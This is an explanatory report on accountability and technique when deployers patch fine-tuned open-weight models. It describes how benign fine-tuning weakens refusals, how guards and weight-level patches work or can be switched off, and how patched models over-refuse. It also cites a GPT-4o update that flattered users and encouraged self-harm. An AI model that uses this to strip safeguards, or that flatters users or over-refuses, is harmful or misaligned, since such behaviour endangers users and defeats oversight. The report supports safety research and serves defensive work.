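# Who is responsible when deployers add cheap safety patches to open-weight AI models

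## Who is involved when a deployer adds a safety fix to an open model?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies build products on such models, often starting from a version that somebody else has trained further for a particular job. That extra training can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A company that notices or suspects this can add a safety patch, which is a fix that reduces harmful outputs without repeating the model's original safety training. The patch may come from another party. If it fails and somebody gets hurt, up to four parties contributed to the model's answer: the original developer, whoever trained the model further, the company that deployed it and whoever made the patch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, calls it unclear who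 should answer for open-weight models that people modify for harmful purposes. Responsibility is arguably even harder to assign when the modifications were made in good faith, since there is no obvious wrongdoer.

### Weights, safety training and fine-tuning

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training, which sets these numbers, is the expensive part. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two open-weight models has about 117 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of processor time to train, yet it runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training for free. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all from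 Chinese developers, among the most capable current open-weight models.

An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open source in science and software traditionally implies public code, data and methods, whereas many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. Someone who downloads such a model can therefore change it freely without being able to reconstruct how it came to behave as it does.

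Developers usually add safety training after a model has acquired its general abilities, using further examples until it reliably declines certain requests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI first filtered hazardous biological material out of the training text, then trained the models to refuse requests for things like illicit advice and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The refusals are stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, not in a separate safety component that later training could leave unchanged.

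In fine-tuning, someone continues training a released model on a smaller dataset, perhaps of medical questions or computer code. A popular low-cost method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. These added weights form an adapter, which a user can attach to the model or remove. A safety patch can also be an adapter.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused. After brief fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, the model responded to the same request with a numbered plan. After the same amount of training on school mathematics problems, it still refused.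 Of the 138 models they fine-tuned, all on harmless data, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the originals.

Fine-tuned models' internal states still carry the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, even when the models refuse fewer harmful ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, here to sort requests into harmful and harmless. At the end of the user's request, it separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer, harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side, and the shift was larger in models that had lost more of their refusals. Fine-tuning therefore weakens the step from this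 information to a refusal. The probe shows what information the internal states carry but not whether the model uses it, so this locates the change without fully explaining it. Still, it offers some hope for repairs that take few resources, because the distinction does not need rebuilding.

In the same experiments, the team repeated each recipe three times, changing only the random seed. Rates of harmful compliance typically differed by about 5 percentage points between repeats, and in the worst case by 26. This matters for accountability because even someone who knows every line of the training data has to test the finished model to find out whether its refusals survived.

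### What a base developer loses on release

The base developer is the organisation that trained and released the original model. It cannot return users of an open-weight model to an earlier version, as the operator of a hosted model can, because the hosted model's weights stay on the operator's own servers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which by the time of the comparison was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

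A developer that releases a model's weights loses more than the ability to recall them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can no longer observe deployments or trace a particular misuse to its source, and that a corrected version helps only where downstream users choose to install it. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, co-wrote that framework, and developers have an interest in stressing what they cannot do, but the technical point is hard to dispute. OpenAI also acknowledges that after release it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access, and Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls release irreversible.

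The base developer still has some control. Before release, it decides what to filter from the training data, how thoroughly to test the model and what to document. Afterwards, it can publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one. Hosting sites can also take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones who have kept a copy. The developer can also see some derivatives of its model. Tse and colleagues mention monitoring those that are publicly hosted and using digital fingerprints that might link a derivative to its source. These methods give a partial view of what people publish, but reveal much less about what a company runs privately on its own machines.

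### The four parties

The base developer knows the original model better than anyone else, but Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider it unlikely that it could predict or mitigate the risks of every later modification.

The fine-tuner comes next, training the released model further and sometimes publishing the result. A fine-tuner can be a large company or one person with a rented processor. They choose the data and the method, whether to test the result for safety, and what to disclose. Williams and colleagues point out that fine-tuners may lack the access to the underlying model, or the information about it, needed to identify the risks they have introduced.

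Public documentation often omits a model's training data and safety measures. While preparing *Safety Direction Adapter*, a study of a safety patch, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters derived from four small base models on Hugging Face. They kept the 1,298 whose model cards (the descriptions that publishers post with a model) contained relevant keywords, and used a language model to screen those cards. It classified 362 as identifying the training dataset and 147 as documenting any safety-related intent or measures. Even the smaller figure calls for caution, because the researchers recorded a safety note for one of the models they went on to study whose publisher had deliberately removed its refusals.

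The patch author makes the safety patch. Han and Takahashi, for example, work at a Japanese national research institute. They derive their patch once from a base developer's safety-trained model and package it as an adapter for other fine-tunes from the same family. A patch author controls how the patch works, which models to test it on and what to claim about it. The author cannot test every fine-tune, because some do not exist yet, and an author who publishes a patch for free download may never learn who attached it to which models.

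The deployer is, in ordinary use, the organisation that offers the model to people in a product or service, though statutes define the word in their own ways. It chooses the model and the patch, and it can test the two together, monitor conversations and shut the service down. It may be the only party with access to the assembled system, but it may also know the least about how the model and patch were made. Han and Takahashi envisage a short procedure in which the deployer identifies the model's base family, then loads and applies the matching adapter. They describe doing this without measurement as a "low-assurance" option, suited to lower-stakes uses or to the interval before an audit, and they want deployers to measure the model with and without the patch before any high-stakes release.

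These are roles, and one organisation can fill several of them. A deployer that fine-tunes its own model and writes its own patch has only the base developer upstream. Adding a patch can also change a company's role. Williams and colleagues use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another party's model by fine-tuning or other techniques, but not for those who use a model as it is. On a natural reading, a company that runs a downloaded model unchanged becomes a downstream developer once it attaches a safety adapter. A definition based on modification can therefore have the odd effect of giving a company new duties because it tried to make a model safer.

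The four parties often share little information. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, for each participant's limited view beyond its direct contractual partners. Free downloads can limit that view further, because the parties may never have been in contact. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why the party at the end of such a chain may be unaware of a risk. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons, or may not realise that they have created a risk. The risk may also arise only when separate components interact. This last reason is especially relevant to safety patches, because a fine-tune and an adapter can each behave exactly as their developers reported and still fail when combined.

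### Four meanings of accountability

Casper and colleagues note that long supply chains make it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, warns of a "responsibility gap" when every participant blames the others. It recommends allocating accountability before deployment instead of reconstructing it after an incident. That is sensible, but people use the word "accountable" for at least four different things, and the recommendation leaves open which of them to allocate.

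Sometimes they mean a duty that regulation sets in advance, such as testing a system or keeping records. The duty applies whether or not anyone comes to harm, and a public authority enforces it. The European Union's AI Act largely consists of such duties.

Liability begins with an injury. The injured person seeks compensation, and a court decides whether the defendant is legally responsible. The claimant must show a lack of reasonable care under negligence rules, but not under strict liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses the AI Act alongside the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which extends strict liability to the manufacturers of defective components and software. Regulation and liability can lead to different results for the same company, which may break a testing duty without hurting anyone, or complete every required test and still owe compensation.

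A promise in a contract or licence is narrower, because in general it binds only those who accepted it. An open-weight model's licence can restrict what the downloader does and limit what the publisher promises. People who later use a chatbot built on the model usually haven't agreed to the licence for either the model or the patch.

Moral responsibility is usually thought to depend on what a party could control and what it knew or should have found out, and many people would add who stood to gain. It does not depend on any of these instruments, so a patch author whose licence disclaims all liability can still deserve blame for advertising a patch as universal after testing it on only three models. A manufacturer can also be legally liable without being to blame, because strict liability does not require carelessness.

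### A hypothetical case

In this invented case, a private company runs a website that helps people claim state benefits. It builds a chatbot to explain the rules and help users complete forms, but not to decide claims. The chatbot runs on a fine-tune of a well-known open-weight model, which the company downloaded. The fine-tuner, a stranger who publishes under a username, trained it on ordinary questions and answers about public services. The model card describes the task and the dataset but contains nothing about safety. The base developer had given the original model safety training and published test results for it.

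The company's engineers know that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so they look for a fix and find a safety adapter that a research group offers free for models of the same base family. The group tested it on three sibling models (other fine-tunes of the same original) and reported that all three refused more harmful requests with the adapter attached. It did not test the adapter on the fine-tune the company chose, and its download page has no promise or warning about untested models.

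The company attaches the adapter, tries a few dozen questions about benefits, finds the answers sensible and launches the service. It does not compare how often the model refuses requests with and without the adapter. It has not paid any of the other three parties, and its only contact with them has been downloading their files.

Some weeks later, a user whose payment is late says she cannot afford her heart medicine and asks how to make half the tablets last the month. The chatbot gives her a reduced schedule. She follows it and ends up in hospital. Afterwards, the engineers put her question to each version of the model. The original model declines to give a schedule and recommends speaking to a pharmacist. The fine-tune gives the schedule with or without the adapter. The three sibling models all decline with the same adapter attached.

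## How do these safety patches work?

The company in the hypothetical case attached an adapter, which changes a model's weights. It could instead have chosen a patch that leaves the weights alone, the simplest of which only requires typing some text. Patches differ mostly in where they act as a request passes through the model.

A language model splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the model's weights to calculate an update from the current numbers, then adds it to them. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations, or internal states. The model calculates the next token from the final activations, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A patch can add text to the input, screen the input or output, insert extra embeddings,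 shift the activations or edit the weights. All of these except weight edits happen at inference time, while the model is producing an answer. A weight edit happens once, when the deployer loads the model or earlier, and affects every later answer.

### Instructions and guard models

A system prompt is text that the deployer places before every user's message, and it can include instructions to refuse unsafe requests. Han and Takahashi used one throughout their tests of the Safety Direction Adapter (SDA), instructing each model to avoid harmful content and to "politely refuse" anything unsafe or illegal. Patched and unpatched models received the same prompt, so any effect of the adapter was in addition to the prompt's.

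An instruction works only if the model follows it, and fine-tuning changes the weights that determine whether it does. A fine-tuned model that has lost some of its refusals may therefore also respond less to an instruction asking for them. Even on models that haven't lost refusals this way, a short instruction may do little. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried "Generate safe responses" as a baseline in *Patching LLMs Like Software* and got only small improvements.

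A guard model avoids this dependence because it is a separate classifier with its own weights. An input guard checks the user's message before the main model receives it, and an output guard checks the answer before the user sees it. The output guard matters most when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful answer. When a guard flags a message or an answer, the deployer's software can block it, replace it with a stock refusal or pass it to a person.

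Deployers can choose from many guards in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, includes Meta's Llama Guard 4, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. It also includes Qwen3Guard, which Qwen (2025) built to screen both prompts and responses. *BELLS-O* (2026), another comparison, adds commercial products, such as Lakera Guard, and general-purpose chat models used as guards.

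Many guards are trained to detect a fixed list of harm categories, but newer ones let the deployer write the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight guard that takes a written policy and the content to judge, then gives the deployer a verdict and the reasoning behind it. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) describes a smaller guard that takes the policy as a yes-or-no question and returns a score. The deployer can change either guard's rules without retraining it.

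This flexibility moves some of the work, and arguably some of the responsibility, from the guard's maker to the deployer. One of NVIDIA's guards has a category for "Unauthorized Advice", which might have caught the answer to the user who asked how to stretch her heart tablets. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard lists nine kinds of violation and treats everything else as safe. None of the nine covers careless medical advice, so a deployer who copied that policy would still send her the schedule, even with the guard working correctly.

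Some guards don't need a second model. *PGuard* (2026) distinguishes external guards from "native" ones, which base their decisions on signals inside the model they protect. Cao and colleagues' probes suggest that such signals can survive fine-tuning. However, a native guard has to be fitted to the particular model, whereas an external one needs only the text.

### A learned prefix

Arif and colleagues propose a patch that a vendor could ship between major releases, like a software update. It resembles a system prompt, but its content is learned through training. The vendor puts 50 extra embeddings in front of the user's request and adjusts their values until the model behaves more safely, without changing the model's own weights.

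The vendor trains the prefix to make the flawed model imitate a safer one. In the first stage, the vendor collects the safer model's answers to a set of prompts and adjusts the prefix until the flawed model gives similar ones. The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and adjusts the prefix to make the safer model's answer more likely relative to the other. Arif and colleagues discard pairs in which the safer model's answer is itself unsafe or barely better. The vendor needs only the safer model's text, so it could use a competitor's hosted model if its terms allow that.

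For Llama-2-7B, the prefix has about 0.2 million parameters. Arif and colleagues compare it with a rank-16 LoRA adapter, which has 40 million parameters, roughly 200 times as many. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. A rank-1 LoRA adapter has 2.5 million parameters, about 12 times as many as the prefix.

Unlike most software updates, these patches don't always accumulate. When the team averaged a prefix trained against toxic language with one trained against gender bias, the result gave no protection against toxicity. The team also trained each prefix for one particular model, so a deployer running someone else's fine-tuned model would probably need a new prefix, or at least need to retest the existing one.

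### Shifting the activations

*Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents SafetyLock, a method intended to make one patch work on many fine-tuned models. It starts from the original model and a set of questions, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. One question asks whether the model agrees that the rapper Jay-Z is an idiot. The unsafe answer agrees, and the safe one says that an AI cannot provide opinions. What the patch treats as safe therefore depends on who wrote the answers.

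The team runs safe and unsafe answers through the model and records the activations of its attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. They train a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, then keep the heads whose classifiers do best on examples not used in training. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, they keep 24 heads. Each head's safety direction is its average activation on safe answers minus its average activation on unsafe ones.

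SafetyLock comes in two forms. In the live form, software adds a multiple of the safety direction to each chosen head's output whenever the model produces a token, and the operator can change the strength at any time. In the other form, someone adds the same amounts once to the model's bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Both forms add the same amount whether a request is about baking or explosives, so the operator has to find a strength that stops harmful answers without making the model refuse ordinary ones.

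### Adding a safety vector to the weights

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) describes RESTA, a patch that works only on the model's weights. The patch author subtracts the weights of a less safe version of a model from those of the original, safety-trained version. The result is a safety vector, δ, with one entry for every weight it will modify. Adding a fraction of this vector, γδ, to a fine-tuned model's weights completes the repair. The paper uses γ = 0.5 throughout.

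The reasoning behind the patch assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights toward the new task and also a distance *a* backwards along δ. Adding γδ then leaves a shortfall of *a* − γ, so the repair is exact when γ equals *a*. But nobody knows *a* for a stranger's fine-tune, and the calculation also assumes that the lost safety lies along δ.

The less safe version has to be chosen carefully because developers usually train for helpfulness and safety together. Subtracting a model from before that training would give a vector that mixes the two. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead subtract a copy that they have made less safe but that keeps its general helpfulness. Their method also has an optional step in which the patch author edits the fine-tuner's work. This step resets a random 30% of the fine-tuner's changes to zero and scales up the rest, so that fewer changes interfere with the safety vector.

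### The Safety Direction Adapter, step by step

SDA also edits the weights, but it uses a direction found in the model's activations. The edit is small enough to distribute as an ordinary adapter.

**Finding the direction.** Han and Takahashi feed the original safety-trained model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. In the version they feature most, the harmful prompts come from nine public test suites and the harmless ones from five. For each prompt, they record the model's internal state at the last position before an answer would begin, which is where Cao and colleagues saw the effect of fine-tuning. They then subtract the average state for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones and scale the difference to length 1, which gives the unit direction *v*.

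**Forming the change.** For each weight matrix that they want to patch, they calculate

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

Here W is a matrix from the original model, a grid of numbers that a layer uses to write its result into the internal state. ΔW is the change added to W, and the number λ sets its strength. The symbol vᵀ means *v* written as a row instead of a column. Multiplying vᵀ by W gives another row, vᵀW, whose entries measure how strongly each part of the layer's input pushes the output along *v*. Multiplying the column *v* by that row gives a grid the same size as W.

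Every column of this grid is a multiple of *v*, so the change has rank 1 and the adapter needs to store only one column and one row for each matrix. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, that is 4,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

To attach the patch, the software adds each stored ΔW to the corresponding matrix when the deployer loads a fine-tune of the same original model. Nobody has to recalculate *v* or train anything.

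Suppose, as an invented example, that each state is two numbers, and that the states average (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8). Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let λ be 0.2. Then vᵀW is 0.6 × (1, 2) + 0.8 × (3, 1) = (3, 2), and ΔW has the rows (0.36, 0.24) and (0.48, 0.32).

Suppose a harmful request reaches this layer as the input (1, 1). The original matrix turns it into (3, 4), and the part of that output along *v* is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If fine-tuning changes the second row of the matrix from (3, 1) to (2, 1), the output becomes (3, 3) and the part along *v* drops to 4.2. Adding ΔW changes the output to (3.6, 3.8) and raises the part along *v* to 5.2, slightly above the original 5. For an input such as (2, −3), where the original matrix's output has no part along *v*, the patch doesn't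 change the output.

In general, the patch adds λ times the original matrix's output along *v* for the same input. SafetyLock gives every request the same push, whereas SDA's push grows with the strength of the signal. A harmless request that happens to produce a strong signal therefore also gets a strong push, which is one likely cause of over-refusal.

The formula also suggests how the patch could fail. Fine-tuning could change the earlier layers so much that a harmful request looks ordinary by the time it reaches this one. The original matrix would then write little along *v*, and a fifth of that small amount would not restore a refusal. This could explain why the adapter in the hypothetical case worked on three sibling models but failed on the company's own.

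Han and Takahashi tried a single direction for the whole model and a separate one for each layer. With a single direction they generally set λ to 1. With separate directions they used 0.2 on models of one to two billion parameters and 0.4 on larger ones. They lowered λ from 1 only when the model's output collapsed in a small trial, so the published settings keep the model stable but may not give the best balance between safety and usefulness.

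A patch may not fully fit every fine-tune of the same base model. Pruning, which removes parts of a network, had changed the shape of some matrices in one of the larger models in the study, so only part of the patch attached.

SafetyLock and SDA both assume that a direction from the original model keeps its meaning in the fine-tunes. To support this, Zhu and colleagues examined one attention head in Llama 3 and found that the pattern of safe and unsafe answers barely moved under several kinds of fine-tuning, all of which they had done themselves. Han and Takahashi looked at models that other people had published and found much more variation. They calculated a refusal direction for each fine-tune and compared it with the original's using the cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among eight relatives of one small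 Llama model, and the model at 0.18 improved more overall with the adapter than the other seven. The directions are evidently less stable than Zhu and colleagues' evidence suggests, but a patch can still work when the cosine is low.

### Who can make, inspect and remove a patch

| Patch | When it acts | Who can make it | Who can inspect it | How the deployer switches it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
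| System prompt | Inference time | Anyone who can write an instruction | Anyone with access to the text | Deletes the text |
| Guard model | Inference time | A developer with labelled examples; the deployer, where the guard accepts a written policy | Anyone can test an open-weight guard; the deployer can read its own policy | Stops sending text to the guard |
| Learned prefix | Inference time | Anyone with the model's weights and a safer model's answers | Anyone with the file, but only by testing, since the numbers do not spell out words | Leaves the prefix out |
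| SafetyLock | Inference time, or a one-time edit | Anyone with the original weights and pairs of safe and unsafe answers | Anyone with the directions; the answer pairs reveal more, if the author publishes them | Sets the strength to zero, or reloads the unedited model |
| RESTA | When the model loads, or earlier | Anyone with the original weights and the means to train a less safe copy | Anyone with the vector, or with the weights from before and after | Reloads the unpatched fine-tune |
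| SDA | When the model loads | Anyone with the original weights and two sets of prompts | Anyone with the adapter file | Detaches the adapter |

The patches in this table call for different kinds of inspection. A lawyer can read a system prompt. An engineer can open an SDA file and confirm which matrices it changes and that each change has rank 1, but needs a test on the deployer's own model to tell whether *v* separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

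Whoever runs the model can switch a patch off. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes safeguards built into a model from external ones such as content filters, which it says "can be trivially disabled". The Institute still considers external safeguards useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as protections that downstream developers can build into their products. Casper and colleagues, some of whom work at the Institute, also call external filters very valuable to release alongside open models.

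These judgements are compatible because they concern different people. Someone who downloads a model in order to misuse it will leave the guard out. A visitor to the benefits website can't remove the guard and can only try to word a question so that it gets past. For a company patching its own product, the main risk of easy removal is that one of its own engineers might turn off the guard because it slows the service down or annoys customers with needless refusals.

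A patch merged into the weights is still easy to undo for anyone who has kept the unpatched fine-tune. But if a deployer publishes the merged weights, people who download them get a single set of numbers with no separate patch to examine or remove, and they depend on the documentation to learn that a patch exists.

Published safety directions can also be misused, because knowing how to strengthen a model's refusals can help people weaken them. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to release their adapters in stages, after a misuse review. This precaution is reasonable, but until the adapters are released, deployers have to take the patch author's test results largely on trust.

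## How well do the patches work on real fine-tuned models?

Patch authors usually test on models they fine-tuned themselves, so they know exactly what changed, while a deployer who downloads someone else's fine-tune usually doesn't. Han and Takahashi come closer than most to the deployer's position because they tested SDA on 20 models that other people had published. SDA helped on average, but it left seven of the models worse overall, and the scoring is uncertain enough to cast some doubt on the average.

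### The damage before patching

Han and Takahashi chose eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B, both small models. They later added four fine-tunes each of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen. They took 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, used about 60% of them to find the safety directions and kept the rest for scoring.

Each model has four scores out of 100, and higher is always better. The safety score is the share of harmful requests the model does not comply with, and the cyber score measures the same thing for requests that could help a hacker. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless but alarming-looking requests the model answers, so a score of 30 means it refused 70%. General ability is accuracy on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. The overall mean weights the four scores equally.

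| Llama-3.2-1B | Safety | Cyber | Over-refusal | General ability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety-trained model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Eight relatives, unpatched | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| The same eight with SDA | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| The same eight with RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| The same eight with SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |

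Before any patch, the fine-tuned Llama models scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety and 9.5 points lower on general ability than the original, and were slightly more likely to answer harmless requests. The general-ability figures mean little at this size, because even the original scored only 16.9, and one of the two tests is a four-option exam on which guessing would score about 25%.

The small Qwen models' average safety score had not fallen, but their over-refusal score had dropped from 46.4 to 26.3, which means they refused far more harmless requests than the original did. A safety patch pushes a model to refuse more requests, when a deployer of one of these models would probably want it to refuse fewer.

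A fine-tune's stated purpose was a poor predictor of its safety. One publisher had trained a Llama model on a content-safety dataset from NVIDIA, and it scored 14.2 points lower than the original on safety and 29.9 points lower on cyber misuse. Another publisher had deliberately tried to remove a model's refusals, but its safety score fell by only 1.9 points. Either the removal barely worked or the scoring missed much of its effect.

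In other recent measurements, the damage was also common and hard to predict. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four models on harmless data in up to five subjects. In 15 of 16 cases, the fine-tuned model refused fewer harmful requests than the original. Training on computer code lowered one model's refusal rate by 0.3 points and another's by 64.5. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares published medical models with the models they were fine-tuned from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

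### What SDA recovered

With the adapter attached, the average safety score of the eight Llama models rose from 50.9 to 59.3, higher than the original model's score. The overall mean rose by 2.3 points, recovering about 55% of the 4.2 points lost.

The 55% recovery in the mean came from safety, where the patch added more than the models had lost. General ability accounted for more than half of the drop in the mean, and the patch recovered none of it, so the figure does not mean that the patch repaired half of the damage. The eight models also include the version of Llama from before Meta's safety training, which is not a fine-tune of the safety-trained original. Its mean rose by 6.1 points, while the other seven gained about 1.8 on average.

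On the four small Qwen models, the mean score rose by 2.8 points. Most of that increase came from a 9-point gain on cyber misuse. The over-refusal score, which accounted for about two-thirds of the damage, fell by another 1.9 points.

RESTA, the patch that adds a safety vector to the weights, matched SDA's overall gain on the Llama models. It improved safety less but left the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests, which many deployers would prefer. SafetyLock did much worse: it raised the safety score by 5.8 points, but the over-refusal score fell by 13.8 and the models lost nearly all their general ability. This fits its design, which applies the same adjustment to every request. Zhu and colleagues had reported that SafetyLock cut harmful answers from about 60% to under 1%, but they tested it on models they had made toxic themselves. Han and Takahashi ran RESTA and SafetyLock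 at one fixed strength each, and a weaker setting might have reduced SafetyLock's side effects. SDA is also their own patch, so they have an interest in how it compares.

### What the averages hide

Three of the eight Llama models scored worse overall, by 1.1, 1.8 and 2.0 points, with the same adapter that raised another's score by 6.5. One of the three, Vikhr-Instruct, was already 6.2 points safer than the original before it was patched. The adapter made it only half a point safer and worsened its over-refusal score by 4.8 points.

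The results were no better on larger models, which are closer to what a company would deploy. At 8 billion parameters, the mean score rose by 0.6 points, but two of the four fine-tunes declined. At 27 billion, safety rose by 5.6 points and cyber by 3.1, but the over-refusal score fell by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5, so the mean fell by 0.4. Two of the four fine-tunes at this size also declined.

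A model's mean score can rise even when it refuses almost every harmless request. Han and Takahashi tried six ways of calculating the safety direction. One of them, which applies a single direction throughout the model at full strength, raised the small Qwen models' cyber score by 26.8 points but cut their over-refusal score by 21.8 points to 4.6, meaning they refused about 95% of the harmless test requests. Their overall mean still rose by 1.1 points.

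The patch author's small choices can also determine whether a model improves. The main version of SDA took the harmless prompts for its safety direction from the over-refusal and general-ability benchmarks. When Han and Takahashi used ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection instead, Vikhr-Instruct went from losing 1.8 points to gaining 0.5. A Qwen model's gain grew from 0.2 to 2.8, although its safety gain shrank from 4.6 to 1.6. They tried this on only two models, chosen because the main version had worked poorly on them, so it may not be better in general. But a deployer who downloads the finished adapter would have no reason to suspect that the choice of harmless prompts mattered so much.

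### How far to trust the scores

Han and Takahashi scored the patch on different prompts from the ones they used to build it, but both sets came from the same benchmarks. The results therefore indicate how well the patch handles similar prompts, but real users write differently. The prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas a determined user who is refused will reword the request and try again.

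The larger problem is deciding what counts as a refusal. There were too many answers for people to read, so Han and Takahashi had three AI models label each one and used the majority label. On 275,966 answers from patched models, all three judges agreed only 22.4% of the time. Each judge chose between two labels, and three coin tosses would match 25% of the time. The judges weren't necessarily guessing, since they agreed more often on multiple-choice questions, and judges with opposite leanings can disagree more often than coin tosses would. Still, labels with so little agreement are weak evidence for differences of two or three points.

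Relying on a single judge can reverse the result. Han and Takahashi rescored the same answers with one judge at a time, leaving out a few models whose scores did not reproduce closely enough:

| Judge | Change in safety, small Llama models | Change in safety, small Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | +8.5 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +12.1 | −3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.1 | −22.0 |

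Two of the three AI judges, taken alone, showed no safety gain on the Llama models. Han and Takahashi defend the majority vote as steadier than the alternatives, but say the gains indicate only the direction of the effect, not its precise size. They did not have people label a sample, but they did compare the majority vote with a fourth AI judge. It agreed with the majority on 79.2% of answers from one harmful-request benchmark but only 52.5% from a cyber benchmark, barely better than chance. The cyber gains therefore deserve less weight than the safety gains.

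AI judges can do much better than this. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two commercial models and three people rated the severity of 80 samples on a five-point scale. The models gave the same rating as a person for 86.7% of final responses, and they agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of delusional or distressed users, also reports substantial agreement between human safety ratings and each of three AI judges, though the judges were much less reliable at rating empathy.

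The type of harm seems to matter a great deal. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), AI judges recognise explicit harms such as violence fairly well but are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) cites evidence that common safety judges, including Llama Guard, miss many harms that depend on who is asking. The chatbot's answer about heart tablets is an example, because a schedule for taking half the tablets contains nothing violent or illegal, and a judge can detect the danger only by taking the patient into account.

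Results also vary by benchmark, even for a single model. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on medical data, and it refused 79.5% of harmful requests from one well-known benchmark and 22.1% from another, so a patch author could truthfully report either number. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) likewise finds that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the judge. Canada's National Research Council, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), recommends repeated testing across the settings a user could choose.

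### The learned prefix

Arif and colleagues report much larger improvements for their prefix, but they tested each prefix on the model they had trained it for, so their results don't show whether one patch works on a model that someone else has fine-tuned.

In the main experiment, each model received prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and generated 25 continuations of each. A prompt counted as a failure if any continuation was toxic. The prefix cut the failure rate from 99.2% to 12.5% on Llama-2-7B, from 98.3% to 45.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 96.7% to 12.5% on Aya-23-8B. Simply instructing Llama-2-7B to generate safe responses left the rate at 83.1%.

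The gains also held on a second dataset that Arif and colleagues did not use in training, where the rate for Llama-3-8B fell from 80.8% to 17.5%. This is a harder test than the one Han and Takahashi used for SDA. Arif and colleagues also tried attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and the patched models resisted them as well as the safer reference models did.

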